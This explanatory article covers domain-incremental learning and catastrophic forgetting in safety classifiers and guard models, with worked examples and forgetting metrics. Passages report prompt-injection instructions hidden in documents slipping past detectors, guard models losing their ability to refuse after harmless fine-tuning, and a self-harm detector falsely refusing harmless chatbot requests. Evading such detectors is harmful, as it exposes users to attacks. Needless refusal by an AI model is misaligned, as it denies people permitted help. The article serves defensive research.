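# Domain-incremental learning for safety classifiers and the design of its benchmarks

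## What is domain-incremental learning, and which changes in a safety classifier's inputs does it cover?

Domain-incremental learning means training a machine-learning model on one kind of input after another while the set of possible answers stays the same. The goal is a single model that performs well on every kind of input it has been trained on so far, including the earliest. Domain-incremental learning is part of continual learning, the study of how models can keep learning as their data change.

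For example, a website's toxicity filter labels comments as toxic or acceptable, and it catches the word "idiot". Users notice this and start to write "id10t", which gets through because nothing like it appeared in the training data. The operator then trains the filter on labelled comments with digits in place of letters, and it learns to catch "id10t". The filter must also still catch "idiot", but the new training data contain only disguised comments, so they don't ensure this. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from nine such tricks in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, and their examples include "idi0t".

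### Basic terms

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or acceptable so that the surrounding system can block, flag or allow it. The content can be a comment, an image, a program file or a question to a chatbot. A safety classifier that screens a language model's prompts or answers is called a guard model.

Safety classifiers make two kinds of error, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available guard model, argues that a test has to cover both. A guard that misses harmful requests offers little protection, and one that blocks many harmless prompts may be too restrictive to use. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it falls when harmful items become rarer, even if recall and the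 false-positive rate stay the same.

The input distribution, P(x), describes how likely each input x is to occur. English comments on a cooking site and on a gaming forum have different input distributions. P(y|x) is the probability that an input x has the label y. For a safety classifier, this is in effect the policy's rule for labelling comments.

A domain is a kind of input with its own distribution, such as text disguised in one way, posts from one platform or images from one generator. Whoever builds the dataset decides where one domain ends and another begins, for example whether swapped letters and inserted symbols count as one domain or two.

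Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with first demonstrating it in simple neural networks. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss was much worse than any seen in people. If the filter forgot in this way, it would miss plain insults after the update.

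### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Papers on continual learning often use the same datasets but test different things. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) proposed a way of sorting them that has since become common. The categories depend on whether the model is given, at test time, the part of the training sequence an input comes from and, if not, whether it has to infer it.

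In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task to perform. Suppose a company teaches one network to spot spam, then fraudulent listings, then posts about self-harm. Whoever calls the network specifies which check to run. In the notation of van de Ven and colleagues, the model learns a function X × C → Y, where X is the inputs, C is the contexts (the parts of the training sequence, here the three checks) and Y is the labels within a context. The company could avoid forgetting by keeping a separate network for each check, so the interesting problem is whether what the network learns for one check can help with the others.

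In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't told which domain an input comes from and doesn't need that information to classify it. The toxicity filter receives only the comment, with no label indicating that it uses digits for letters. The possible answers are "harmful" and "acceptable" in every domain, so the filter can answer without identifying the disguise. The function it learns maps inputs directly to labels (X → Y). Keeping a separate network for each domain works only if something first identifies the domain, which can be hard and is not always the best way to solve the problem.

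In class-incremental learning, the model must infer which training round an input's class belongs to. For example, a moderation model that labels the type of violation might first learn hate speech and threats, then fraud and self-harm in a later round. Afterwards it must choose among all four, so it has to distinguish threats from fraud even though it never saw both in the same round. The function it learns is X → C × Y, where X is the set of inputs, C is the set of training rounds, and Y is the set of labels within a round.

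Van de Ven and colleagues ran one toy problem in all three ways to see how much the sorting matters. The problem, Split MNIST, divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five pairs of digits, and the network learns one pair at a time. Their comparison includes two baselines that appear in almost every paper on the subject. Sequential fine-tuning, the usual lower baseline, trains on each domain in turn with no protection against forgetting. Joint training, the usual upper baseline, trains on the data of all domains together. Van de Ven and colleagues label them "none" and "joint", while Kang and colleagues label them "Stream" and "Joint" and report average accuracies of 65.64% and 86.35%, respectively.

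| Scenario | The model receives | The model returns | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Input and name of the task | A label within that task | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Input only | A label that all domains share | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Input only | One class out of all those seen | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The figures are final test accuracies, averaged over the five pairs. The middle row's 60.13% is what near-total forgetting would produce, because with two possible labels, a network that had mastered the last pair and guessed on the four earlier ones would score 60%. The upper row shows that the same network, with the same number of training steps, can learn all five pairs if it sees them together.

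It is less clear how far this applies to a safety classifier. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, the network sorts digits into two groups, for example even and odd. A "0" and a "2" belong to the same group but don't look alike, so learning one pair of digits helps little with the next. Toxic comments disguised in different ways have more in common than those digits do. van de Ven and colleagues concede that datasets split by class are less realistic for the domain-incremental case, which they thought might be the least studied of the three. Split MNIST shows that severe forgetting can happen with fixed labels, but it is little guide to how severe forgetting will be for insults.

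Neither reference line is a strict limit. In the same study, a method that replays generated features scored 79.14% on the task-incremental version of a harder image problem, Split CIFAR-100, where joint training scored 78.78%. The gap is tiny, but it shows that a model can score above the "upper" line. Operators can also use joint training in practice if the old data still exist. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report that practitioners in industry tend to periodically retrain the whole network from scratch on all data, despite the cost.

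*Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (2026), which describes a task in a public challenge on audio recognition, divides domain-incremental learning into two forms. In the domain-aware form, the model is told at test time which domain an input belongs to, and in the domain-agnostic form it is not. The domain-aware form is easier, and under the 2022 categories it is closer to task-incremental learning. Attackers don't identify the technique they are using, so the domain-agnostic form is the relevant one for safety classifiers. From here on, "domain-incremental" means that form.

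### The problem stated formally

Let D₁, D₂, …, D_T be datasets that arrive in this order, one for each of T domains. Each dataset holds pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and has a training part and a test part. The label y always comes from the same set, {acceptable, harmful}. At step t the developer updates the classifier's parameters θ with the training part of Dₜ. The test then covers the test parts of all domains so far, D₁ to Dₜ. Apart from the two labels, which replace an arbitrary number of classes, this is the problem statement in *Language as an Anchor* (2025), a paper on image recognition. What the developer wants is the θ that minimises

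Σᵢ₌₁…ₜ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Pᵢ [ L(f_θ(x), y) ],

where f_θ is the classifier, Pᵢ is the distribution of domain i, E is the average over that distribution and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The sum runs over every domain up to t. The training data at step t come from domain t alone. That mismatch is the whole difficulty.

*Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons why earlier data may be missing: storage costs grow with the data, old examples raise privacy concerns, and sometimes no one is allowed to keep them. The privacy reason is plausible for moderation, since comments and chatbot prompts come from users. The strict form of the problem forbids any access to old training data. Many methods relax this and use replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of earlier domains into later training. The memory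 budget is the number of earlier examples a replay method may keep. A result means little unless this budget is reported, since a budget large enough to hold everything turns the problem back into joint training.

The statement doesn't specify whether the classifier is told during training where one domain ends and the next begins. Van de Ven and colleagues call it good practice to state this explicitly. Benchmarks usually present each domain in a separate block. In real traffic, the new disguise is more likely to appear gradually, mixed with plain insults and older disguises. Van de Ven and colleagues extend their definitions to cover such streams by letting each observation come from any combination of domains. An operator may then need out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs unlike the training data, to notice that there is something to learn.

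Published definitions also differ on what has to stay fixed. *Language as an Anchor* requires only that every domain have the same label set. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) fixes the label set and the "underlying task" but lets the joint distribution P(x)·P(y|x) change as a whole. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which domain drift is a change in P(x) that leaves both P(y|x) and the overall share of each label, P(y), unchanged.

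The loosest definition is too loose for a safety classifier, because the label "harmful" can stay on the list for years while the policy behind it changes completely. The strictest one seems too strict, because harmful content is far more common in some places than in others, and *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025) sensibly counts such differences in class shares as part of the shift between domains. A workable middle position allows P(x) and the share of harmful items to change but requires that an input that was harmful remain harmful.

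### Which changes fit the definition

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It uses "virtual drift" for cases where the inputs change but every past input keeps its label, and "real drift" for cases where the same input gets a different label than before. The changes that a moderation team meets are sorted into these two categories below.

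| Change | Do old inputs keep their labels? | Domain-incremental? |
|---|---|---|
| New disguise, language, platform or image generator | Yes | Yes |
| New harm category, with only "harmful" or "acceptable" as output | Yes, if such content was not in the old data as acceptable | Formally yes |
| New harm category that the classifier must name | Yes | No, class-incremental |
| Changed policy | No | No |

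New disguises fit domain-incremental learning most clearly. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of virtual drift. In an expansionary drift, the inputs move into a region that the model has never seen, as with the output of a new image generator. In a zoom-in drift, they concentrate in a region that the training data covered only thinly. For example, "id10t" might appear five times in the original training data and later appear five thousand times a day. The old classifier learned only roughly how to handle that region, and its performance now depends on it.

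Domain-incremental learning also covers new subject matter and new formats, because the kind of text changes while the verdict is still safe or unsafe. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, argue that guard models mostly target general conversation, which leaves language models exposed to harmful requests full of technical jargon. *UniGuard* (2026) tests guard models on traces, the records of the steps an AI agent takes, as well as on the prompts and responses that such models usually screen.

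Adding a new platform counts as domain-incremental learning only if the same input should get the same label on every platform. "I'm going to kill you tonight" is ordinary talk before a match on a gaming forum but a threat almost anywhere else. If a classifier receives only the sentence, it cannot label it correctly for both kinds of platform, and better protection against forgetting would not help. The solution is to include the platform in the input or to run two classifiers.

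New harm categories are hard to classify. Suppose a filter for insults and threats must now also catch instructions for fraud. The output is still one of two labels, so formally this is a new domain. Split MNIST has the same ambiguity, since "0" and "2" belong to the same class under one reading and to different classes under another. But fraud instructions are new content in a way that a misspelt insult is not, and there is no reason to expect that knowledge of insults will transfer to fraud. If the old training data contained fraud instructions labelled as acceptable, the update also reverses those labels, which makes it a change of policy rather than a new domain.

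A classifier's score depends heavily on whether it has to name the category of unsafe content. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) measured Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, both ways on the same test. The model was 67.71% accurate at separating safe from unsafe content, but its macro F1 for naming the category (precision and recall combined into one number, then averaged over the categories) was 2.34 out of 100. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 88.29% and 68.99. Much of the gap before fine-tuning probably came from a mismatch between the model's own list of categories and the benchmark's, which fine-tuning repairs, but naming the category remained clearly harder afterwards. A benchmark that adds categories but keeps a binary label therefore tests an easier task than one that requires the category names, and the two results should not be compared directly.

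Domain-incremental learning does not cover a change in policy. For example, a forum that used to allow tips on extreme fasting might ban them. The posts are the same, so P(x) has not changed, but the correct label for these tips has. Cossu and colleagues point out that forgetting may be desirable in such a case, because the model should not preserve two rules that contradict each other. The usual remedies for forgetting are then counterproductive. Replaying stored posts with their old labels would teach the classifier the old policy. A benchmark that rewards memory of old domains cannot represent this change, because it counts every departure from an old label as an error.

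Lesort and colleagues add criterion drift, in which the data stay the same but the goal of learning changes. They note that it affects learning in much the same way as real drift, because the expected behaviour changes. This is roughly what happens when an operator decides that wrongly blocking users has become too big a problem and accepts some loss of recall to reduce false alarms.

Real updates often mix these. A company that launches in a new country gets a new language and a new legal standard on the same day. Domain-incremental learning also differs from the similarly named domain adaptation, which moves a model from a source domain to a target domain without necessarily remembering the source, according to Lesort and colleagues. Domain adaptation is enough if the old platform has shut down, but not if the classifier still receives both "idiot" and "id10t".

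### A self-harm detector moves from Reddit to chatbot logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a change of domain at a company that was building its own guard models. Their detector flags text that promotes or depicts self-harm. They trained it on human-written Reddit posts, using a forum about suicide for the harmful class and a forum for teenagers for the acceptable class. They held back a tenth of the 40,000 posts for testing, and on those the detector had a precision of 98.13%, a recall of 96.03% and a false-positive rate of 1.77%.

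Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on 20,000 prompts and responses from a language model's internal logs. They included only entries that five people had all labelled the same way, which probably made the set easier than raw traffic. Precision fell to 30.19% and recall to 35.96%. They conclude that such detectors become almost unusable in deployment because of false refusals, in which the system declines to answer harmless requests.

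Their own figures suggest that the clearer damage from the change of domain is in recall. Working back from the percentages, the logs held about 89 harmful entries, and the detector missed 57 of them. It raised 106 flags, of which 32 were right and 74 wrong. The false-positive rate on the logs was 0.37%, lower than on Reddit, so roughly 1 harmless entry in 270 met a false refusal. Precision is low mainly because self-harm makes up less than half a percent of the log entries, against about half of the Reddit test posts. Even with the recall and false-positive rate it had on Reddit, the detector would have reached a precision of only about 20% on the logs. The false refusals are still real, and it is a serious nuisance for whoever reviews the flags that most of them are wrong.

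Zhang and Ren suspected two changes, the machine-written style and the much wider range of topics. To test the effect of style, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the paraphrases. Recall dropped from 96.03% to 69.85%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. To check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, they computed a similarity score, which was above 0.8 for more than 98% of the pairs. That check is fairly weak. In one of the two pairs they print, the paraphrase omits the sentence in which the writer speaks of feeling alone, and the detector's label changes from harmful to acceptable. Some of the drop in recall may therefore be due to lost content rather than style.

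To fix this, Zhang and Ren collected log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged and trained a new model with these as a third, "neutral" class beside the two Reddit classes. On the logs, precision rose to 82.18% and recall to 93.26%, which works out to 83 harmful entries caught and 18 false alarms. The gain in recall is harder to explain than the gain in precision, because by their description the added entries were all harmless. They also do not report whether the 20,000 test entries excluded the added ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

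Their remedy is joint training, since they still had the Reddit posts and trained on old and new data together. They did not try fine-tuning the finished Reddit detector on the logs alone, which would have required less computation.

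## Why does training on a new domain damage detection in the old ones?

Suppose Zhang and Ren had fine-tuned their Reddit detector on the chatbot logs alone. Training would have adjusted the detector's weights, the numbers that set how much each feature of an input counts, to reduce its errors on the logs. But the same weights also determine how it classifies Reddit posts. An adjustment that fixes one error on the logs and causes ten on Reddit would still lower the loss, which measures only errors on the logs.

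### An example with four comments

A very small classifier is enough to show this. A logistic classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. If the total (the score) is above zero, it labels the comment harmful. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of harm. This classifier has three features, each either 1 or 0:

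- x₁: the comment has symbols inside words
- x₂: the comment uses coded slang
- x₃: the comment contains a masked insult

The classifier starts with weights (1, 0, 1) and a bias of −1. In the old domain, a harmful comment, "you id!ot", has features (1, 0, 1), and an acceptable comment has none, (0, 0, 0). They score 1 and −1, so the classifier labels both correctly. In the new domain, a harmful comment in coded slang has features (0, 1, 0), and an acceptable comment about the singer Ke$ha has features (1, 0, 0). The slang comment scores −1, so the classifier misses it, and the Ke$ha comment scores 0, exactly on the boundary.

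The classifier now trains on the new pair alone with gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a logistic classifier, the gradient from one comment is (p − y) times its features, where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. The bias counts as a feature that is always 1. The slang comment has p = 0.27, so its error p − y is −0.73, and the Ke$ha comment has an error of 0.5. The two gradients sum to (0.5, −0.73, 0) for the weights and −0.23 for the bias. A step of size 2 subtracts twice these amounts, and a second step repeats the calculation with the updated weights and bias.

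| | Weights | Bias | Old harmful | Old acceptable | New harmful | New acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| After step 1 | (0, 1.462, 1) | −0.538 | 0.462 | −0.538 | 0.924 | −0.538 |
| After step 2 | (−0.737, 2.030, 1) | −0.707 | −0.444 | −0.707 | 1.323 | −1.444 |
| Alternative | (0, 2, 2) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last four columns are scores. After two steps the classifier gets both new comments right but misses "you id!ot", which now scores −0.444. The loss on the new pair falls from 2.01 to 0.79 to 0.45, so a developer who watches only the new data sees steady progress. But the loss on the old pair rises from 0.63 to 0.95 to 1.34, and the second step slightly increases the total loss over all four comments, from 1.74 to 1.79.

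The damage was avoidable. The model can fit both domains, since the weights in the last row classify all four comments correctly. Gradient descent can also find such weights if it takes two steps of the same size on all four comments together, which is why replay can help. Stopping after the first step would also have worked here, but a developer with no old comments to test on couldn't know that.

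The weight on masked insults stays at 1 because neither new comment contains one, so the classifier still treats a masked insult as evidence of harm. It misses the comment because the comment also has symbols inside words, which now count as evidence against harm.

### Gradient interference

In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) test whether learning one example damages another by taking the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients. If it is positive, a small gradient step on one example also lowers the loss on the other, which they call transfer. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on the other, which they call interference.

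In the example above, the dot product between "you id!ot" and the Ke$ha comment is −0.27 at the start, so the two comments interfere. Between "you id!ot" and the slang comment it is +0.20, because both push the bias upwards. The sum is only −0.07, so the slang comment offsets most of the harm. By the second step, the classifier already handles the slang fairly well, so that comment pushes less, and the sum drops to −0.18.

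Riemer and colleagues point out that interference and transfer both require shared weights. Giving each domain its own weights would therefore prevent both. Losing transfer would be a drawback for a toxicity filter, because learning to detect one way of disguising toxic text may help it detect the next, as can happen in DynEscape, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues.

The dot product describes a very small step of plain gradient descent, but common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients and rescale the step for each weight, so their steps can point in a different direction from the current gradient. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) therefore compares the loss gradients with the displacement the optimiser actually produces.

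A bigger problem arises in deep networks. Once a network has trained on the old domain until its loss is at a minimum, the old gradient is close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero too, which wrongly suggests that new training will do no harm. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, use curvature instead:

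increase in old loss ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here Δθ is the total change in the weights during the new training, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the old loss bends in each direction. The old loss barely bends in most directions, so a random change of the same size would do almost no damage. Peng and colleagues found, however, that nearly 10% of the update (by squared length) fell within the 0.06% of directions where the old loss bends most. This alignment caused around a thousand times more forgetting than random changes would. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

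Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves the network's weight matrices with low effective rank, meaning that most of what passes through them is squeezed into a few directions. Gradients from the new task pass through the same matrices, so they end up in the same few directions that the old task depends on. A single-layer model doesn't have this problem, and the data alone determine how much it forgets. The four-comment example therefore leaves out a cause that probably matters a great deal for real guard models, although the mathematical argument covers simplified linear networks at the first step of new training, and the experiments use standard image and text tasks rather than safety classifiers.

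### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the content harmful. In the old domain above, symbols inside words and masked insults each perfectly separate the harmful comment from the acceptable one. The data do not favor the insult over the symbols, and the classifier starts out relying equally on both.

The first step on the new data brings the weight on symbols down to zero, the correct value. The second step makes it negative, because the only new comment with symbols is harmless. The classifier has replaced one shortcut with its opposite, which makes it miss the old insult. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) studies such "local" spurious features, which don't generalise beyond part of the training sequence. It argues that they seem to play a major role in performance losses that researchers usually attribute to catastrophic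 forgetting.

A detector may even learn the domain instead of the harm. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. Biswas trained a standard classifier on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) of standalone prompts. When it screened realistic documents, it flagged essentially all of them, with a false-positive rate near 1.0. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, was about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

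Biswas dropped the detector from the study after concluding that it was recognising the domain. The account is only a few sentences long, and the detector may instead have learned nothing about domains and behaved arbitrarily on unfamiliar text. Either way, it would have had almost perfect recall on a test set containing only attacks.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives more systematic evidence of how easily this can happen. Fomin combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. The datasets were also easy to tell apart, as a separate classifier identified the correct one 96.6% of the time.

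Fomin trained classifiers on all but one dataset at a time and tested them on the one left out. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Datasets with only one label don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless.

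Fomin also looked at the 50 most influential features in classifiers built on interpretable features of the activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of them lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out, compared with 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and other reasonable cut-offs give anything from 14% to 56%. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the classifiers to do worse on unfamiliar datasets. That drop in performance is well established, but it's less clear which features are responsible.

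### Forgetting versus never having learned

Poor detection in a domain counts as forgetting only if the classifier used to do better there. To check this, a developer has to test the classifier on the same items before and after the update.

Detectors can also miss attacks without having forgotten anything, as the main experiment in *Confidently Wrong* shows. Biswas tested three publicly released detectors without retraining them, and set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts. When an instruction hidden in a document overrode the language model's task, the detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of attacks. They typically gave the missed attacks a probability of less than 1%.

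The change of domain isn't the whole explanation either, because at these thresholds the detectors already missed more than half of the standalone attacks. But it clearly matters for at least one detector, ProtectAI-v2, which gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, because the probability was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around the instruction.

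It would become forgetting if a developer trained these detectors on hidden instructions alone and they then caught fewer standalone attacks.

### When the embeddings change under a fixed classifier

Some safety classifiers are small models that take a language model's embeddings as input. If the operator updates the language model but not the classifier, the embeddings the classifier receives no longer mean quite the same thing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by training a logistic classifier on embeddings of comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and then adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

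In one reported experiment, noise of size 0.02 reduced ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. The classifier made 72% of the resulting errors with confidence above 0.80. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence without labelled data could easily miss the failure.

The noise is probably much larger than the rotation of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. Since the embedding has a length of 1, this rotates it by roughly 31 degrees.

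They again report a ROC-AUC near 50% for a variant that adds the same fixed vector to every embedding. This result is also hard to reconcile with the formulas, because for a linear classifier the added vector should shift all scores by almost the same amount and leave their ranking, and therefore the ROC-AUC, nearly unchanged.

The noise is also simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that it may not reflect real model updates. They list the size of real drift as unknown. The study is a good reason to retest a classifier on labelled data whenever its underlying model changes, but I wouldn't rely on 0.02 as a threshold for failure.

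This isn't strictly catastrophic forgetting, because no one trained the classifier on anything new. But the same mismatch could arise in domain-incremental learning if an update changed a network's lower layers and left its final classifying layer fixed.

### Granite Guardian after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models (IBM's Granite Guardian, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard) on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. This was meant to imitate an operator adapting a guard model to a specialised field. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%.

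Hossain and colleagues gave each model 20 harmful prompts, so the 85% represents 17 prompts. They used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance and "ambiguous" outputs that were neither. After fine-tuning, all 20 outputs were ambiguous, so the model didn't provide harmful content either. The drop from 85% to 0% is not a drop in recall, because the test didn't score verdicts of "harmful" or "acceptable". The test also included no harmless prompts, so it can't give a false-positive rate.

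Refusal is also an odd thing to measure in a classifier. Before any fine-tuning, LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the harmful prompts and gave ambiguous outputs for 90%. Fine-tuning raised its refusal rate to 15%. It seems more likely that the keywords were a poor match for its outputs than that LlamaGuard-3 was almost useless at first and then improved. WildGuard, whose refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, was also tested more broadly. Across four benchmarks, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by LlamaGuard-3.

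The better evidence that Granite Guardian was badly damaged comes from its internal activations. In the final layer, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models store the distinction between harmful and harmless in a small number of directions, and that fine-tuning damages those directions most. This would fit with Peng and colleagues' findings on curvature.

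But several other internal measures also fell to exactly zero, which might instead mean that the model had broken down completely, for example through a numerical fault. Hossain and colleagues don't report how well the model still performed on ordinary tasks, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. WildGuard also fits their explanation poorly, because its refusals fell sharply while one measure of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly.

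Hossain and colleagues liken the collapse to catastrophic forgetting, and they compared the same models before and after training. However, their experiment is not an example of domain-incremental learning. The Alpaca examples have no "harmful" or "acceptable" labels, so the fine-tuning trained the guard models to answer instructions rather than classify them. An update on labelled prompts from a new domain would keep training the models to classify prompts, and may well do less damage.

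## How is forgetting measured, and which numbers matter for safety?

To measure forgetting, a developer tests the classifier on every domain after each update and records the scores in a table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write this table as a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on domain j after training on domain i. Here is the matrix for an invented toxicity filter that learns three domains in turn:

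| After training on | Plain insults | Digits for letters | Coded slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insults | 90 | | |
| Digits for letters | 78 | 88 | |
| Coded slang | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Each column shows, from top to bottom, how accuracy on one domain changes over time. On plain insults, it falls from 90% to 78% and then to 70%.

### The standard formulas

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, where T is the number of domains:

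A = (1/T) · Σⱼ₌₁…T R(T, j)

For the filter, this is (70 + 80 + 90)/3 = 80%.

Backward transfer, also from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, compares each domain's final score with its score right after the classifier trained on it:

BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σⱼ₌₁…T−1 [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

The sum omits the last domain because no training followed it. For the filter, backward transfer is (−20 − 8)/2 = −14 points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved average performance on the earlier domains.

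Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a measure of forgetting that starts from the best earlier score instead:

F = 1/(T − 1) · Σⱼ₌₁…T−1 [maxᵢ﹤T R(i, j) − R(T, j)]

The filter's forgetting is (20 + 8)/2 = 14 points. Its backward transfer is −14 points, because its accuracy on each domain was highest right after training on that domain. The two can differ in size if a later domain helps an earlier one. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task starts at 0.7, rises to 0.8 after the second task, and then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is −0.2.

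Forward transfer measures how much the earlier domains help with a domain that the classifier hasn't trained on yet:

FWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σⱼ₌₂…T [R(j − 1, j) − bⱼ]

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define bⱼ as the accuracy of a randomly initialised model on domain j. Suppose the filter scores 65% on insults that swap digits for letters when it has only trained on plain insults, and 72% on coded slang just before it trains on coded slang. If bⱼ is 50% for both domains, forward transfer is (15 + 22)/2 = 18.5 points. This baseline is too low for a guard model built on a pretrained language model, because forward transfer would include gains from pretraining. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also allows a reference model as the baseline, which could be the guard model before its first update.

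Not everyone uses these formulas, even when they use the same names. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) measures forgetting on the first task alone and averages backward transfer over every later step. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware, defines forward transfer as the average score on future tasks without subtracting a baseline. If the filter also scores 60% on coded slang after the first domain, its results are:

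| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Average drop from the best earlier score (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 14 |
| Forgetting | Drop on the first domain only (*Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images*) | 20 |
| Backward transfer | Change by the end of training (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | −14 |
| Backward transfer | Change averaged over all later steps (*Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images*) | −13.3 |
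| Forward transfer | Gain over a random model (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | 18.5 |
| Forward transfer | Average score before training (*FreeMOCA*) | 65.7 |

Forgetting scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. If a paper publishes its whole matrix of results, readers can calculate whichever version they need.

### Low forgetting can mean that little was learned

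If the developer trains the filter on plain insults and never updates it, every row of its matrix is 90, 65, 60. Its forgetting is zero, which looks better than 14, but its final average is about 72% instead of 80%.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the inability to learn a new task intransigence. They measure it as a jointly trained model's accuracy on the newest task minus the incrementally trained model's accuracy on that task. If joint training reaches 92% on coded slang, the updated filter has an intransigence of 2 points and the frozen filter 32. Methods that strongly protect old knowledge tend to forget less but learn less. Plain fine-tuning tends to forget more but learn more, and it had the best intransigence score in the comparison in the 2023 survey *Class-Incremental Learning*.

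Backward transfer can be misleading on its own, as an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows. They trained a network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each set, the network ended with an average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it ended at 43% and −40 points. Backward transfer was five times worse, but final average accuracy was only 10 points lower. These figures imply that average accuracy right after training on each set rose from about 61% to 81%, so there was much more accuracy to lose.

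The last row of the matrix matters most to an operator deciding whether to release an update, because it describes the classifier that users will get. Forgetting is more useful as a warning about how much performance on earlier domains the next update might lose.

Averaging the last row is also not enough. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that a high average may mask uneven performance across tasks. A filter that scored 95%, 95% and 50% would have the same 80% average as the one above, but it would do no better than guessing in its worst domain. The worst domain is especially important for recall, since attackers can choose their disguise and will favour one that works. Harmless users don't choose their domain to exploit the filter, so the total number of false alarms depends on how much traffic each domain has. But a high false-positive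 rate in a small domain can still make a service useless to people who work in that domain.

### The same accuracy can hide opposite failures

The forgetting measure subtracts one accuracy from another, so it doesn't show which kind of error has increased. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) criticises it for counting confusion between similar classes as forgetting. A safety classifier with two fixed labels has no new classes to confuse with the old ones. For such a classifier, it matters more that accuracy counts missed harm and false alarms together.

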